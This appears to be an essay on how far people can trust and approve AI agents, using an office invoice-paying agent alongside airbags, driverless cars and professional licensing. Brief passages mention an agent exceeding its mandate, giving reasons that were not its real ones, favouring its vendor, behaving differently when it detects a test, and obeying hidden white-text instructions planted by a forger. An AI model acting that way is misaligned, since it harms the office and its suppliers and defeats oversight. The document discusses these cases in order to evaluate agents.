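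The best-known counterpart for machines is the model in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), and the two models correspond fairly closely. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they base it on performance, process and purpose. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) explains performance as how reliably the machine achieves the operator's goals, process as its inner workings, and purpose as the intent behind it and how well that intent fits the user's goals.

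| Question | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Evidence about the clerk | Evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the work? | Ability | Performance | Examination, references, countersigned payments | Trials on old invoices, with forgeries added |
| Does it work in an acceptable way? | Integrity | Process | Honesty about mistakes, conduct when alone | Trials that tempt it to exceed its mandate, checks on its stated reasons |
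| Whose interests does it serve? | Benevolence | Purpose | Loyalty, absence of conflicts of interest | The vendor's income and contract, choices where vendor and office want different things |

Evidence of ability is the easiest to collect, because the office can count correct payments, separately for each kind of work.

Integrity is harder to test, but some of it shows in behaviour. The office could plant a correct invoice for £6,000, along with a letter from the supplier begging for payment today, and see whether the agent asks permission. It could also leave the partners' private letters in the folder next to a missing invoice. The office can test the agent's explanations too. If the agent says it queried a bill because the price was 3% above the order, the office can run the same bill again with the right price. If the agent still queries it, the stated reason was not the only reason.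 These tests are less reliable if the agent can tell them from ordinary work.

The comparison with the clerk is weakest on benevolence. Mayer and colleagues use the term to mean goodwill towards a particular person, and the most the office can expect from a product is that its makers wanted it to serve customers in general. But the office can check whether the agent favours its vendor. If the vendor earns a fee whenever the agent uses a certain payment service, the office can present pairs of invoices that differ only in whether that service is the cheaper one. An agent that picks the service even when it costs more is serving the vendor. The agent's manner is poor evidence of goodwill or its absence. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which language models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more prone to flattery.

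Both models describe the perceptions that people base their trust on. A confident tone can raise perceived ability without making any payment more accurate, so an evaluator has to look for the quality itself.

### When the bet is worth taking

A person who trusts an agent may still decide not to delegate to it. The finance manager may think highly of the agent but do the job herself because explaining it would take longer. Lubars and Tan, following Castelfranchi and Falcone, describe delegation as a bet in which the delegator weighs each candidate's chance of success against the risks and drawbacks.

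A simple version of the bet needs five quantities. Let p be the probability that the agent does the task properly, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, c the cost of instructing and checking it, and V the value of doing the task oneself. Delegating brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, and the office pays c in either case. So it should delegate when

pG − (1 − p)L − c > V

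Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) − L − c > V, and therefore

p > (V + c + L) / (G + L)

Suppose an invoice doesn't match its order, and resolving the discrepancy and paying the right amount is worth £100 to the office. The finance manager would certainly get it right, but it would take £40 of her time, so V is £60. Instructing the agent and glancing at the result costs £10. If a mistake would send £400 to a forger with no chance of recovery, delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's probability of success is above 470/500, or 0.94. If the bank holds the payment for a day, so that a mistake costs only £40 in phone calls and fees, the threshold falls to 110/140, or about 0.79. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time is therefore worth using only if the bank holds the payment.

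Extra checking can be worth its cost. Suppose the bank offers no hold, but a phone call to the supplier raises c from £10 to £20 and cuts the loss from £400 to £40. The threshold falls from 0.94 to about 0.86. But once V + c exceeds G, the threshold is above 1 and even a perfect agent isn't worth using. Here, that happens when instructing and checking cost more than £40.

The rule also depends on how the office groups the work, because an agent can be accurate enough to justify delegating all the queries together but not the awkward ones alone. The agent in the earlier example gets 99% of routine queries and 70% of awkward ones right, or 84.5% of an even mix. If a mistake costs £40, that exceeds the threshold of 0.79, and delegating everything is worth £68.30 per query on average. But if the manager can quickly tell the two kinds apart, she can delegate the routine queries, worth £88.60 each,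 and keep the awkward ones, worth £60 each, which raises the average to £74.30.

The most obvious problem with the rule is that nobody knows p. An office that cares only about average results can use its best estimate, since expected value is linear in p. Few offices can consider only the average, because a flaw in the agent affects every similar invoice, and a wrong estimate therefore produces many losses at once. Trials improve the estimate, but slowly. An agent with a true success rate of 0.94 would have about a 4.5% chance of handling 50 queries in a row without a mistake, so 50 faultless trials are fairly good evidence that the agent clears the higher threshold, but 20 are not. The rule also leaves out the value of what the office would learn by delegating a few low-stakes tasks first.

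L covers only what the office loses. Suppose a wrong payment costs the office £40 and the unpaid supplier £360. The office's threshold is 0.79, but if it counts both losses, the threshold is 0.94 again. Delegating to an agent at 0.85 would therefore benefit the office but produce a net loss for the office and supplier combined. Adding the supplier's loss to L corrects the calculation, but it isn't the same as asking the supplier to accept the risk.

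V should also include whatever the manager gets from doing the work, such as practice or enjoyment, and it should reflect her own mistakes, which the example ignored. We can't tell from V whether a machine should merely match her or do better, as people often demand.

### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan surveyed people in the United States about 100 tasks, from jury duty to scheduling a meeting. They collected 1,000 responses through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, five per task for each of two versions of the survey. One version asked about doing the task oneself and the other about having someone else, such as an expert, do it. Respondents chose between no AI, AI that assists, AI that leads with human help, and full automation. The most common choice was AI that assists. When Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task, full automation was not the preference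 for any of the 100.

Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with the belief that the machine could do the task reliably (0.52 in the personal version of the survey and 0.59 in the expert version), followed by the belief that it would protect the respondent's interests (0.48 and 0.52). In Lee and See's terms, these beliefs concern performance and purpose. Their third term, process, showed no significant correlation, but the survey item measured whether people needed explanations in order to trust the machine rather than whether they thought its workings were sound.

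In the decision rule, a larger loss raises the threshold considerably, yet none of the risk measures correlated significantly with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. Perhaps respondents who imagine a task don't vividly imagine it failing. Respondents also disagreed a lot about the same task, and each task had only five answers, so the averages are rough. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since few respondents in 2019 could have used anything like a modern agent.

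Seven years later, Wheeler and colleagues found people more willing to delegate. Across 2,601 ratings by 289 respondents, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases, a lot of it in 25.8%, and none in 16.0%. These results don't establish a trend, because the tasks, scales and samples all differ. About 62% of the respondents in 2026 had a positive or very positive attitude to AI. Wheeler and colleagues also asked them to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, which, in terms of the rule, came close to telling them that p was high and asking about everything else.

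Even so, trust had a stronger association with desired automation than anything else measured. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more desired automation. The association with expected savings was much smaller, and the analysis detected none with privacy concerns. On average, respondents rated their trust in an AI agent at 3.02, in a human worker at 3.41, and in a team of both at 3.43. For mental health and emotional support, they refused any automation in 31.8% of ratings. Opinion was divided on personal finance, the domain closest to the office's bills, where respondents chose complete automation in 17.0% of ratings and none in 18.7%.

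Wheeler and colleagues also asked how far each task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about. The answers had no detectable independent association with how much respondents wanted to automate. The finding concerns friends and family in imagined scenarios, so it provides little direct evidence about suppliers. But it gives no reason to expect that delegators will include other people's losses in L unprompted.

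### Whether trust follows performance

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the conditions at hand. Measuring calibration requires someone who knows the right answers, so surveys of willingness to delegate can't do it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured it in an experiment with 248 participants from the research platform Prolific. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. The researchers chose them so that three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

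One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action as the agent took it, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. Participants scored a point for trusting a sound plan or distrusting a flawed one.

The average score for plans was 0.50, which is what someone would get by trusting all six. Group scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones. Judging by their scores, participants in the group that could change nothing trusted the sound plans about 87% of the time and the flawed ones about 86%, so their trust hardly depended on whether a plan was sound. Participants did somewhat better at judging the execution, with an average score of 0.64.

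The measure is a little harsh, because a plan counted as sound only if the researchers gave it the top mark, and some lower-rated plans still worked. The credit card plan had faults, but when the agent ran it without interference, the payment came out right 78% of the time, so it wasn't unreasonable for participants to trust it. Trust in the currency exchange plan had no such justification. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. The agent missed a transaction every time nobody edited the plan, yet 89% of the group that could change nothing trusted the plan.

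Involving people did not significantly improve their calibration overall, although He and colleagues had expected it to. On the alarm-setting task, letting people edit the plan made calibration worse. Editing also had mixed effects on task success. It raised the success rate on the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also edited plans that were already correct. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not supervise its execution. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Among people who hadn't edited the plan, supervision raised success from 6% to 23%, which is still poor. Involvement also made the work more demanding.

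People may therefore put a similar value of p into every calculation when they apply the decision rule. Suppose the finance manager believes that the agent succeeds 95% of the time, but the actual rate is 78%. With a loss of £400, she will delegate because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.94. The office will then lose £20 per query on average, when she could have produced £60 herself.

The participants risked only a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and they used the agent for less than an hour. Office workers who use an agent every day get more feedback, at least about mistakes that someone notices. But experience alone may not help much. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, and their judgements of its execution were slightly less well calibrated.

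Newer agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but that wouldn't necessarily improve anyone's judgement. Someone who trusts every plan scores 0.50 when half of the plans are flawed and 0.95 when one in twenty is. To find out whether people can tell good work from bad, an evaluator has to include enough bad work and report the results for good and bad work separately.

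## How simpler machines are approved, and where that method stops

Engineers can approve most machines by testing them against a performance standard, without asking what anyone thinks of them. Buyers then rely on the result. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organization RAND, gives the example of curtain airbags, which protect people's heads in a collision. Engineers measure how quickly and how fully the bag inflates at a range of temperatures and for several kinds of impact. They also crash cars in a laboratory to see how the bag performs.

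A simplified standard for such a bag might require it to inflate fully within 30 milliseconds of the firing signal at any temperature from −30°C to 80°C (these figures are invented). The function is inflating, the test conditions are the temperatures, and the tolerance is 30 milliseconds. A bag that takes 31 milliseconds fails, even if it is otherwise well made.

A driver who knows nothing about the test can rely on its result because the airbag will face much the same conditions on the road. The airbag stays where the factory put it, the car's electronics send the signal, and engineers know how hot and cold parked cars get. The factory also makes its other airbags the same way as the ones it tested.

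Brakes are a little different, because a car that stops well on a dry test track may slide on ice. A standard can still leave ice out, as long as the driver can see it and slow down. So passing a test justifies relying on a machine when the conditions of use are known and something keeps the machine within them. The car's construction does this for the airbag, and the driver largely does it for the brakes. The office's standing order is like the brakes, because the office has to notice when the lease ends.

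### Counting trials without a failure

Engineers can learn a lot from testing a few bags because they understand how gas and fabric behave. Nobody understands an invoice agent that well, so the office has to count how often it gets the right result. The arithmetic is simplest when the agent makes no mistakes.

Suppose the office wants to show that the agent mishandles fewer than 1% of invoices. If its failure rate is q, it handles each invoice correctly with probability 1 − q, and n invoices in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The office wants n to be large enough that an agent with failure rate q would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

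(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the office needs 299 invoices without a mistake. When q is small, the right-hand side is close to 3/q, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 400 invoices a month |
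|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About three weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Seven and a half months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Six years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 624 years |

"95% confidence" here means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent fails less than 1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the office had reason to believe before the test.

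Even a good agent can fail this test. One that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299. The office could allow one mistake, but it would then need 473 invoices for the same confidence. It also has to choose the rule before the trial starts, because extending the trial every time the agent makes a mistake would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

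The formula assumes that the trials are independent, come from the conditions of use, and all involve the same machine. The office could easily violate all three assumptions. If the 299 invoices come from three suppliers who each use one template, the office has done something closer to three trials than 299. If the invoices come from old post without forgeries, they don't match the conditions of use, where forgeries may arrive. And if the vendor replaces the underlying model, strictly speaking the count has to start again, although the old record still provides some evidence if the change was small.

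### Failures too rare to count

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. They point out that software doesn't wear out and that its faults are there from the start. But nobody can predict which inputs it will receive, so its failures look random from outside. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

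Engineers have traditionally wanted life-critical systems to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

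Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A system that takes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour requirement. If the program kept improving at the same rate, its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

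The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Presumably different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. An office that buys a second agent to check the first should also expect more shared errors than independence would predict, especially if both run on the same model.

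Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a month in use, but ten a second in testing, could meet the same requirement after an expected 16 days of testing. The office's work is also slow enough that it could replay years of post in a few days. However, someone would have to know the right answer for every invoice, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

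Littlewood similarly concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level (SIL) 4, but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

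A modest level of reliability may be enough for routine matching, where the office can fix a mistake with a phone call. It isn't enough to guard against a fraud that would bankrupt the firm, because the office may need to keep the chance of that below one in a million.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, and Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so q is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

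n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

The number of miles needed depends on what the tester wants to know and how sure they need to be. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a tester could rule out an injury rate as high as human drivers' after roughly 4 million miles without an injury. But estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before the cars go on sale.

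When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In June, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported more than 220 million miles through the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Its safety page now lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet almost certainly passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't mean Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, because the miles were not free of deaths. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another car. It would be odd to blame the Waymo car, but the death should count in the comparison because the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's fault. If this were the only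 death, the same formula with one failure allowed would require about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 at its current pace. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The other assumptions are also doubtful. The national death rate covers freeways, country roads and blizzards, but Waymo's safety comparison covers five urban areas and leaves out freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports the company's caveat that these areas get almost no snow. The miles go back to 2019, and Waymo has presumably changed its software many times since then, so the early miles are weak evidence about its current cars.

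The timing also supports Kalra and Paddock. Waymo could accumulate these miles only because it was already running a taxi service, so it couldn't have used them to justify starting one. The company itself describes the data as retrospective validation and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. The data are much better evidence about injuries, which are common enough to compare with the rate for human drivers.

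### Machines that identify the context themselves

So far the difficulty has been one of numbers. Alex John London and David Danks think there is a more basic problem, which would remain even if testing were free. They were responding to a 2016 proposal by the US Department of Transportation to develop new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for automated vehicles and add them to the existing safety standards. The department wanted to test the driving in roughly the way it tests the brakes. London and Danks first published their objection in 2017 and developed it in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

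"Delegating Tasks to Machines" starts from the point that a performance standard sets a tolerance for a function in a given context. A stopping distance, for example, can be judged acceptable only for a specified road. For ordinary parts, something outside the part sets the context. The rest of the car determines the conditions in which an engine module works, and in other cases a person makes sure the conditions are suitable.

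Cruise control is their example of the second kind. A traditional system holds a fixed speed, and the driver has to keep checking that this speed suits the road and traffic. A dynamic system is considerably more capable because it adjusts the speed itself, but the driver still decides when to switch it on and watches for changes that would make it unsuitable. Engineers can therefore write a standard for either system that covers only suitable roads.

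An autonomous car takes over the driver's part of this. It has to work out whether it is on an open road, at a school crossing or approaching an accident, and then choose suitable behaviour. London and Danks argue that developers build such systems for situations that nobody can fully specify in advance and in which there may be no person to identify the context. If so, the tester can't fill in the "given context" part of the standard, so the standard can't be written. London and Danks themselves claim only that it isn't clear whether such standards are possible.

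The office's agent has the same job. A payment system only has to send £900 to the account it is given, but the agent first has to decide whether a document is an invoice, a reminder about an invoice it has already paid, or a forgery, because each calls for a different action.

The argument's first step seems hard to dispute, but the later ones depend on how open the set of contexts is. The electronics that fire an airbag also identify a context, since they have to distinguish a crash from a pothole. Engineers can write a standard for that because there are few relevant contexts and the sensors measure the difference between them fairly directly. So standards are possible for at least some machines that identify contexts. London and Danks seem to allow for this. They list questions that a regulator would have to answer, including whether the set of contexts is closed, whether reliable features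 mark each context, and how quickly a vehicle recovers if it picks the wrong one. They don't consider these questions unanswerable, but many had no answer when they wrote.

The argument also conflates two ways of specifying a context. A tester can describe the situations in which a machine will work, or can specify a population and draw from it at random. The office can draw 299 invoices from last month's post without listing the kinds of invoice. If the agent handles them all correctly, it has also identified their contexts well enough. This answers the claim that no standard is possible, but the number of tests needed becomes a problem again. Random samples contain few rare situations, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to those. Next month's post may also differ from last month's.

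### Restricting, sampling and simulating

London and Danks favour approving vehicles in stages, as regulators do with new drugs. Others have tried to make the original method work, most obviously by restricting the conditions of use until a standard fits them. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, uses the hypothetical example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off course and make its speed estimates inaccurate, so it may hit trees and buildings. If an authority approves it only for light winds over flat ground, testers know which conditions to reproduce.

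Something then has to keep the drone out of high winds. If a person checks the forecast, the drone is in the same position as cruise control, and the standard method works. If the drone decides for itself whether to fly, testers have to evaluate that decision too, but the restriction can still make the problem smaller, because determining whether the wind is below 15 knots is much easier than determining what kind of situation the drone is in.

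Restrictions help less when the boundary is hard to recognize. The office could limit the agent to fifty approved suppliers, but a forger will claim to be one of them, so the agent still has to judge letters. Changing conditions can also take a machine outside its limits. London and Danks describe a delivery truck that serves only a few destinations by fixed routes. When a road closes, the truck has to find another way or stop, and the developers should have decided in advance which. Similarly, a construction site can appear overnight on a freeway that was within a car's limits. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites.

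Testers can also choose situations instead of waiting for them to occur. London and Danks say that a claim such as two million miles without an accident is relatively uninformative, because it doesn't reveal which situations the car met. It is better to list the situations and test each one. This ensures that the trials include forged letters and closed roads, but the list quickly becomes long. Suppose an invoice has five features with two options each, such as typed or handwritten, and pounds or a foreign currency. That makes 32 combinations, and testing each one 299 times takes 9,568 trials. Ten such features make 1,024 combinations, which take 306,176 trials. Testers can skip some of these trials if they have good reason to think that certain features don't interact, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

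A list also leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Suppose the office has shown that the agent fails at most 0.1% of the time on every kind of invoice it listed, but 1% of real invoices are of some other kind. In the worst case the agent gets all of those wrong, and its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the rate the office tested for. Further trials on the listed kinds can't bring that rate below 1%, so the office would do better to look for the kinds it missed.

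Simulation makes it practical to run all these trials. Testers can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times in an afternoon without endangering anyone, and can change the rain, the light and the speed one at a time to find the conditions in which the car performs poorly. London and Danks therefore recommend simulation for early testing, alongside trials in controlled physical settings.

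The drawback is that every simulated trial shares the simulator's mistakes. If simulated rain affects the car's sensors less than real rain does, a million wet runs will all be misleading in the same direction. The formula would count them as a million independent trials, even though they provide little independent evidence about how the car performs in real rain. The office would have the same problem if it used a program to write its forged letters, since the agent might recognize that program's style but miss a human forger's. Developers can check a simulator against real events, but they have the fewest real cases of the rare events that made simulation attractive.

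### Proving instead of testing

In formal verification, engineers state a property in a mathematical language and prove that the program has it for every input that the model of the program allows, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Suppose all the agent's payments must pass through a small piece of ordinary software that refuses transfers above £5,000 unless the finance manager has approved them. An engineer may be able to prove that no request can get a larger payment through without an approval on record. The proof would hold even if the agent received a letter of a kind nobody had thought to test, which no finite number of trials can guarantee.

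Tate and colleagues point out that any claim about a system's dependability can be split into claims about what will never happen, such as "no payment above £5,000 without approval", and claims about what must eventually happen, such as "every valid invoice gets paid". The invoice claim is much harder to prove for the agent because it depends on the language model recognizing a valid invoice.

On a page Butler was responsible for, NASA argues that because nobody can measure a reliability of 1 − 10⁻⁹, engineers have no choice but to build life-critical systems with the most rigorous methods available, which are formal methods. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the lack of a better option. Butler and Finelli accept that no experiment could show whether formal verification or voting between versions works better for ultra-reliable systems. The choice has to rest on extrapolation or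 on reasoning that experiments can't check.

Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. An office that gives its agent direct access to the bank's payment page can't easily add a proof afterwards, because it would first have to route the payments through something simple enough to reason about.

Even in a well-designed system, someone has to state the property precisely. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications for tools to check, and that most existing standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty, if at all. The £5,000 ceiling is easy to formalize because it is already a number. "Don't pay suspicious invoices" is harder to formalize, and a precise substitute such as "don't pay an invoice whose bank details have changed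 in the past week" would let through a forger who changed the details and waited more than a week.

A proof also starts from the machine's representation of the world, which may be wrong. An engineer might prove that a car always brakes when its software reports a pedestrian ahead, but safety also depends on the software reporting the pedestrian. The office could have proof that its agent never pays an account marked as unverified, and still lose £4,900 because the agent accepted a forged letter and marked the account as verified.

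## How people are approved, and what happens when machines sit the same tests

The office can't prove that its clerk would spot a forged letter either. Nobody tested her on 299 of them, and the office relied on a bookkeeping certificate she earned in one afternoon. By the calculation used for machines, an afternoon of questions is very weak evidence of how she would handle the thousands of invoices that followed. Yet hospitals and airlines also rely on people who have passed fairly short examinations, usually with good results. These examinations work because of what examiners already know about people, some of which may not be true of machines.

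### How a doctor gets a licence

A licence is permission from a government to do work that is illegal without it. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) lists education, experience and an examination as typical requirements of credentialing bodies. An American doctor goes to medical school, sits national examinations, and treats patients as a resident while senior doctors supervise her. Her state's medical board checks all this and licenses her to practise medicine in general. If she wants to call herself a board-certified plastic surgeon, she must complete further training and pass that specialty's examinations. She must renew her licence regularly, and the state board can suspend or revoke it if she harms patients.

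Each part of the process for approving doctors makes up for a weakness in another. The examination gives candidates from every school comparable questions, but it can't test how a doctor treats a frightened patient. Her supervisors can see that, but only with the patients who happen to come in, and they may like her too much to judge her harshly. Once she has a licence, her record covers her actual work. The board can revoke her licence, which limits the damage if the earlier judgments were wrong and gives her a reason to be careful.

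Licensing aims only to ensure the minimum competence needed to protect the public. Margolis and colleagues describe a Utah case in which a licensing board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a cosmetology licence. A court sided with her because hair braiding had too little to do with protecting the public.

Who examines the candidates also matters. Margolis and colleagues report that oversight of professions such as medicine and law weakened in the mid-1800s, partly because people thought the schools had improved. More schools then opened to meet demand, and by the end of the century few people still believed their graduates were all equally good. Schools earn fees from the students they keep, so they have a reason to pass weak ones. An AI company that tests its own agent has a similar conflict of interest.

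### From a score to a decision

A test is valid for a purpose if the evidence supports what people conclude from its scores. Margolis and colleagues draw on Michael Kane's work, which treats such a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support.

Suppose the clerk scored 82 out of 100. The office assumes the examiner marked her answers correctly. It infers that she would have scored about 82 on another paper from the same syllabus, which is reasonable if the paper had enough questions. It then infers that someone who answers written questions this well will also handle real invoices well, a step that Kane calls extrapolation. Finally, it decides she is good enough to have the bank login. A paper with a thousand questions would better support the inference about her score on another paper, but it would not support the extrapolation. That requires comparing examination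 scores with how people later do the job.

Examiners often set a pass mark using a method named after William Angoff. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to practise, and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The hard part is agreeing on who is only just good enough. If their estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the candidate would get 3.5 right on average, so the pass mark is 70%.

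Wherever the pass mark is set, some bad candidates will pass and some good ones will fail. Retakes let more bad candidates pass. A weak candidate with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). An AI company could privately test twenty versions of an agent and submit one that passed. If each version had the same 20% chance and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 99% of the time.

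Angoff's imaginary candidate is also a person. A barely competent bookkeeper who gets 30% of the questions wrong probably misses the hard ones. A machine might get the same score by answering every obscure question about foreign tax correctly and missing several that no bookkeeper would miss. Driving examiners partly avoid this problem because they fail a candidate for one dangerous mistake, however good the rest of the drive was.

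### What the examiner takes for granted

A driving test in Britain takes about 40 minutes. Suppose a candidate meets twenty situations in that time, such as junctions and crossings, and handles them all correctly. If the examiner knew nothing else about her, the formula for trials without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

or about 14%. A driver who mishandled one situation in eight could pass this test without being unusually lucky, and she would be lucky to get home afterwards. Hardly anyone who passes drives that badly, so most of the examiner's justified confidence must come from somewhere other than the twenty situations.

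London and Danks point out that driver licensing assumes that anyone who knows the rules and can complete a simple course has the abilities needed for any real driving task. This is reasonable because people have a lot in common. The candidate sees roughly what the examiner sees, so she will recognize a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. She knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child running after it. She also doesn't want to die or kill anyone. None of this is tested, but it all affects how she will drive in situations the test doesn't cover.

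Examiners check abilities that vary between people. A learner driver in Britain has to read a number plate from 20 metres because some people can't. Examiners don't check whether she can tell a pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a bus, since they can assume that of almost everyone.

Abilities also tend to go together in people. Someone who can merge into fast traffic can almost always follow a police officer's hand signals when the traffic lights fail, so the examiner can test the first and assume the second. If the two abilities were unrelated, the examiner would learn nothing about one by testing the other. The assumption isn't perfect even for people, as newly licensed drivers crash more often than experienced ones. But examiners have seen millions of people take the test and then drive, so they know roughly how far they can rely on the assumption.

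### Approving the vehicle and the driver

London and Danks point out that a driverless car would typically need a licence both as a vehicle and as a driver. Regulators traditionally approve vehicles against performance standards, but they license drivers for knowing the rules, recognizing situations and making decisions. Passing both tests wouldn't be enough to show that the car has good judgement, because the vehicle standards don't cover judgement and the driving test assesses it only in candidates who have the abilities examiners take for granted.

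The office's agent also needs two approvals, one for sending payments accurately and one for deciding which payments to send. The bookkeeping examination is a basis for the second approval only when the candidate is human.

The examiner's assumption fails for the agent in at least one respect, because the agent doesn't see what the clerk sees. A forger can put instructions in white text on a white page, which the clerk can't see but the agent may read along with the rest of the invoice. The agent's common sense is harder to judge. A modern language model can explain why a ball in the road is a reason to slow down, so it would be wrong to assume that it has none. But being able to explain this doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply its common sense halfway through a pile of invoices. Nobody has shown that the agent shares the clerk's motives, either.

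The assumption is therefore partly true of the agent. Nobody can work out how far it holds by reasoning alone, and the answer may change with the next model. One way to investigate is to check whether machines that do well in professional examinations also do well at professional work.

### Examination results and real assignments

Language models have been passing professional examinations for years. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, report that GPT-4 and other models scored far above the human average on medical licensing examinations and on the CFA, a qualification for investment analysts. They warn that a model with a good score doesn't necessarily have the expertise of a person with the same score. Doctors take board examinations after medical school, so those who pass have usually had years of training, but an examiner can't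 assume that a model has had anything equivalent.

Several groups have built tests from real work instead. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses assignments from occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from the freelance site Upwork. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from projects that professionals had already completed, and compared its design with those of the other two.

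| Benchmark | Approximate number of tasks | Source of the tasks | Fields covered, out of 55 | Who or what marks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 200 | Industry experts | 16 | Human experts |
| Remote Labor Index | 250 | Freelance projects | 14 | Human experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,500 | Industry experts | 55 | Mostly fixed scripts |

The list of 55 fields is Sun and colleagues' own, so it is not surprising that their benchmark covers all of them.

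In Agents' Last Exam, the agent gets a virtual computer, the input files and a description of the job. A script then usually compares the agent's work with an expert's. Most tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to score above zero. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the path is. Learner drivers similarly fail their test for one dangerous mistake.

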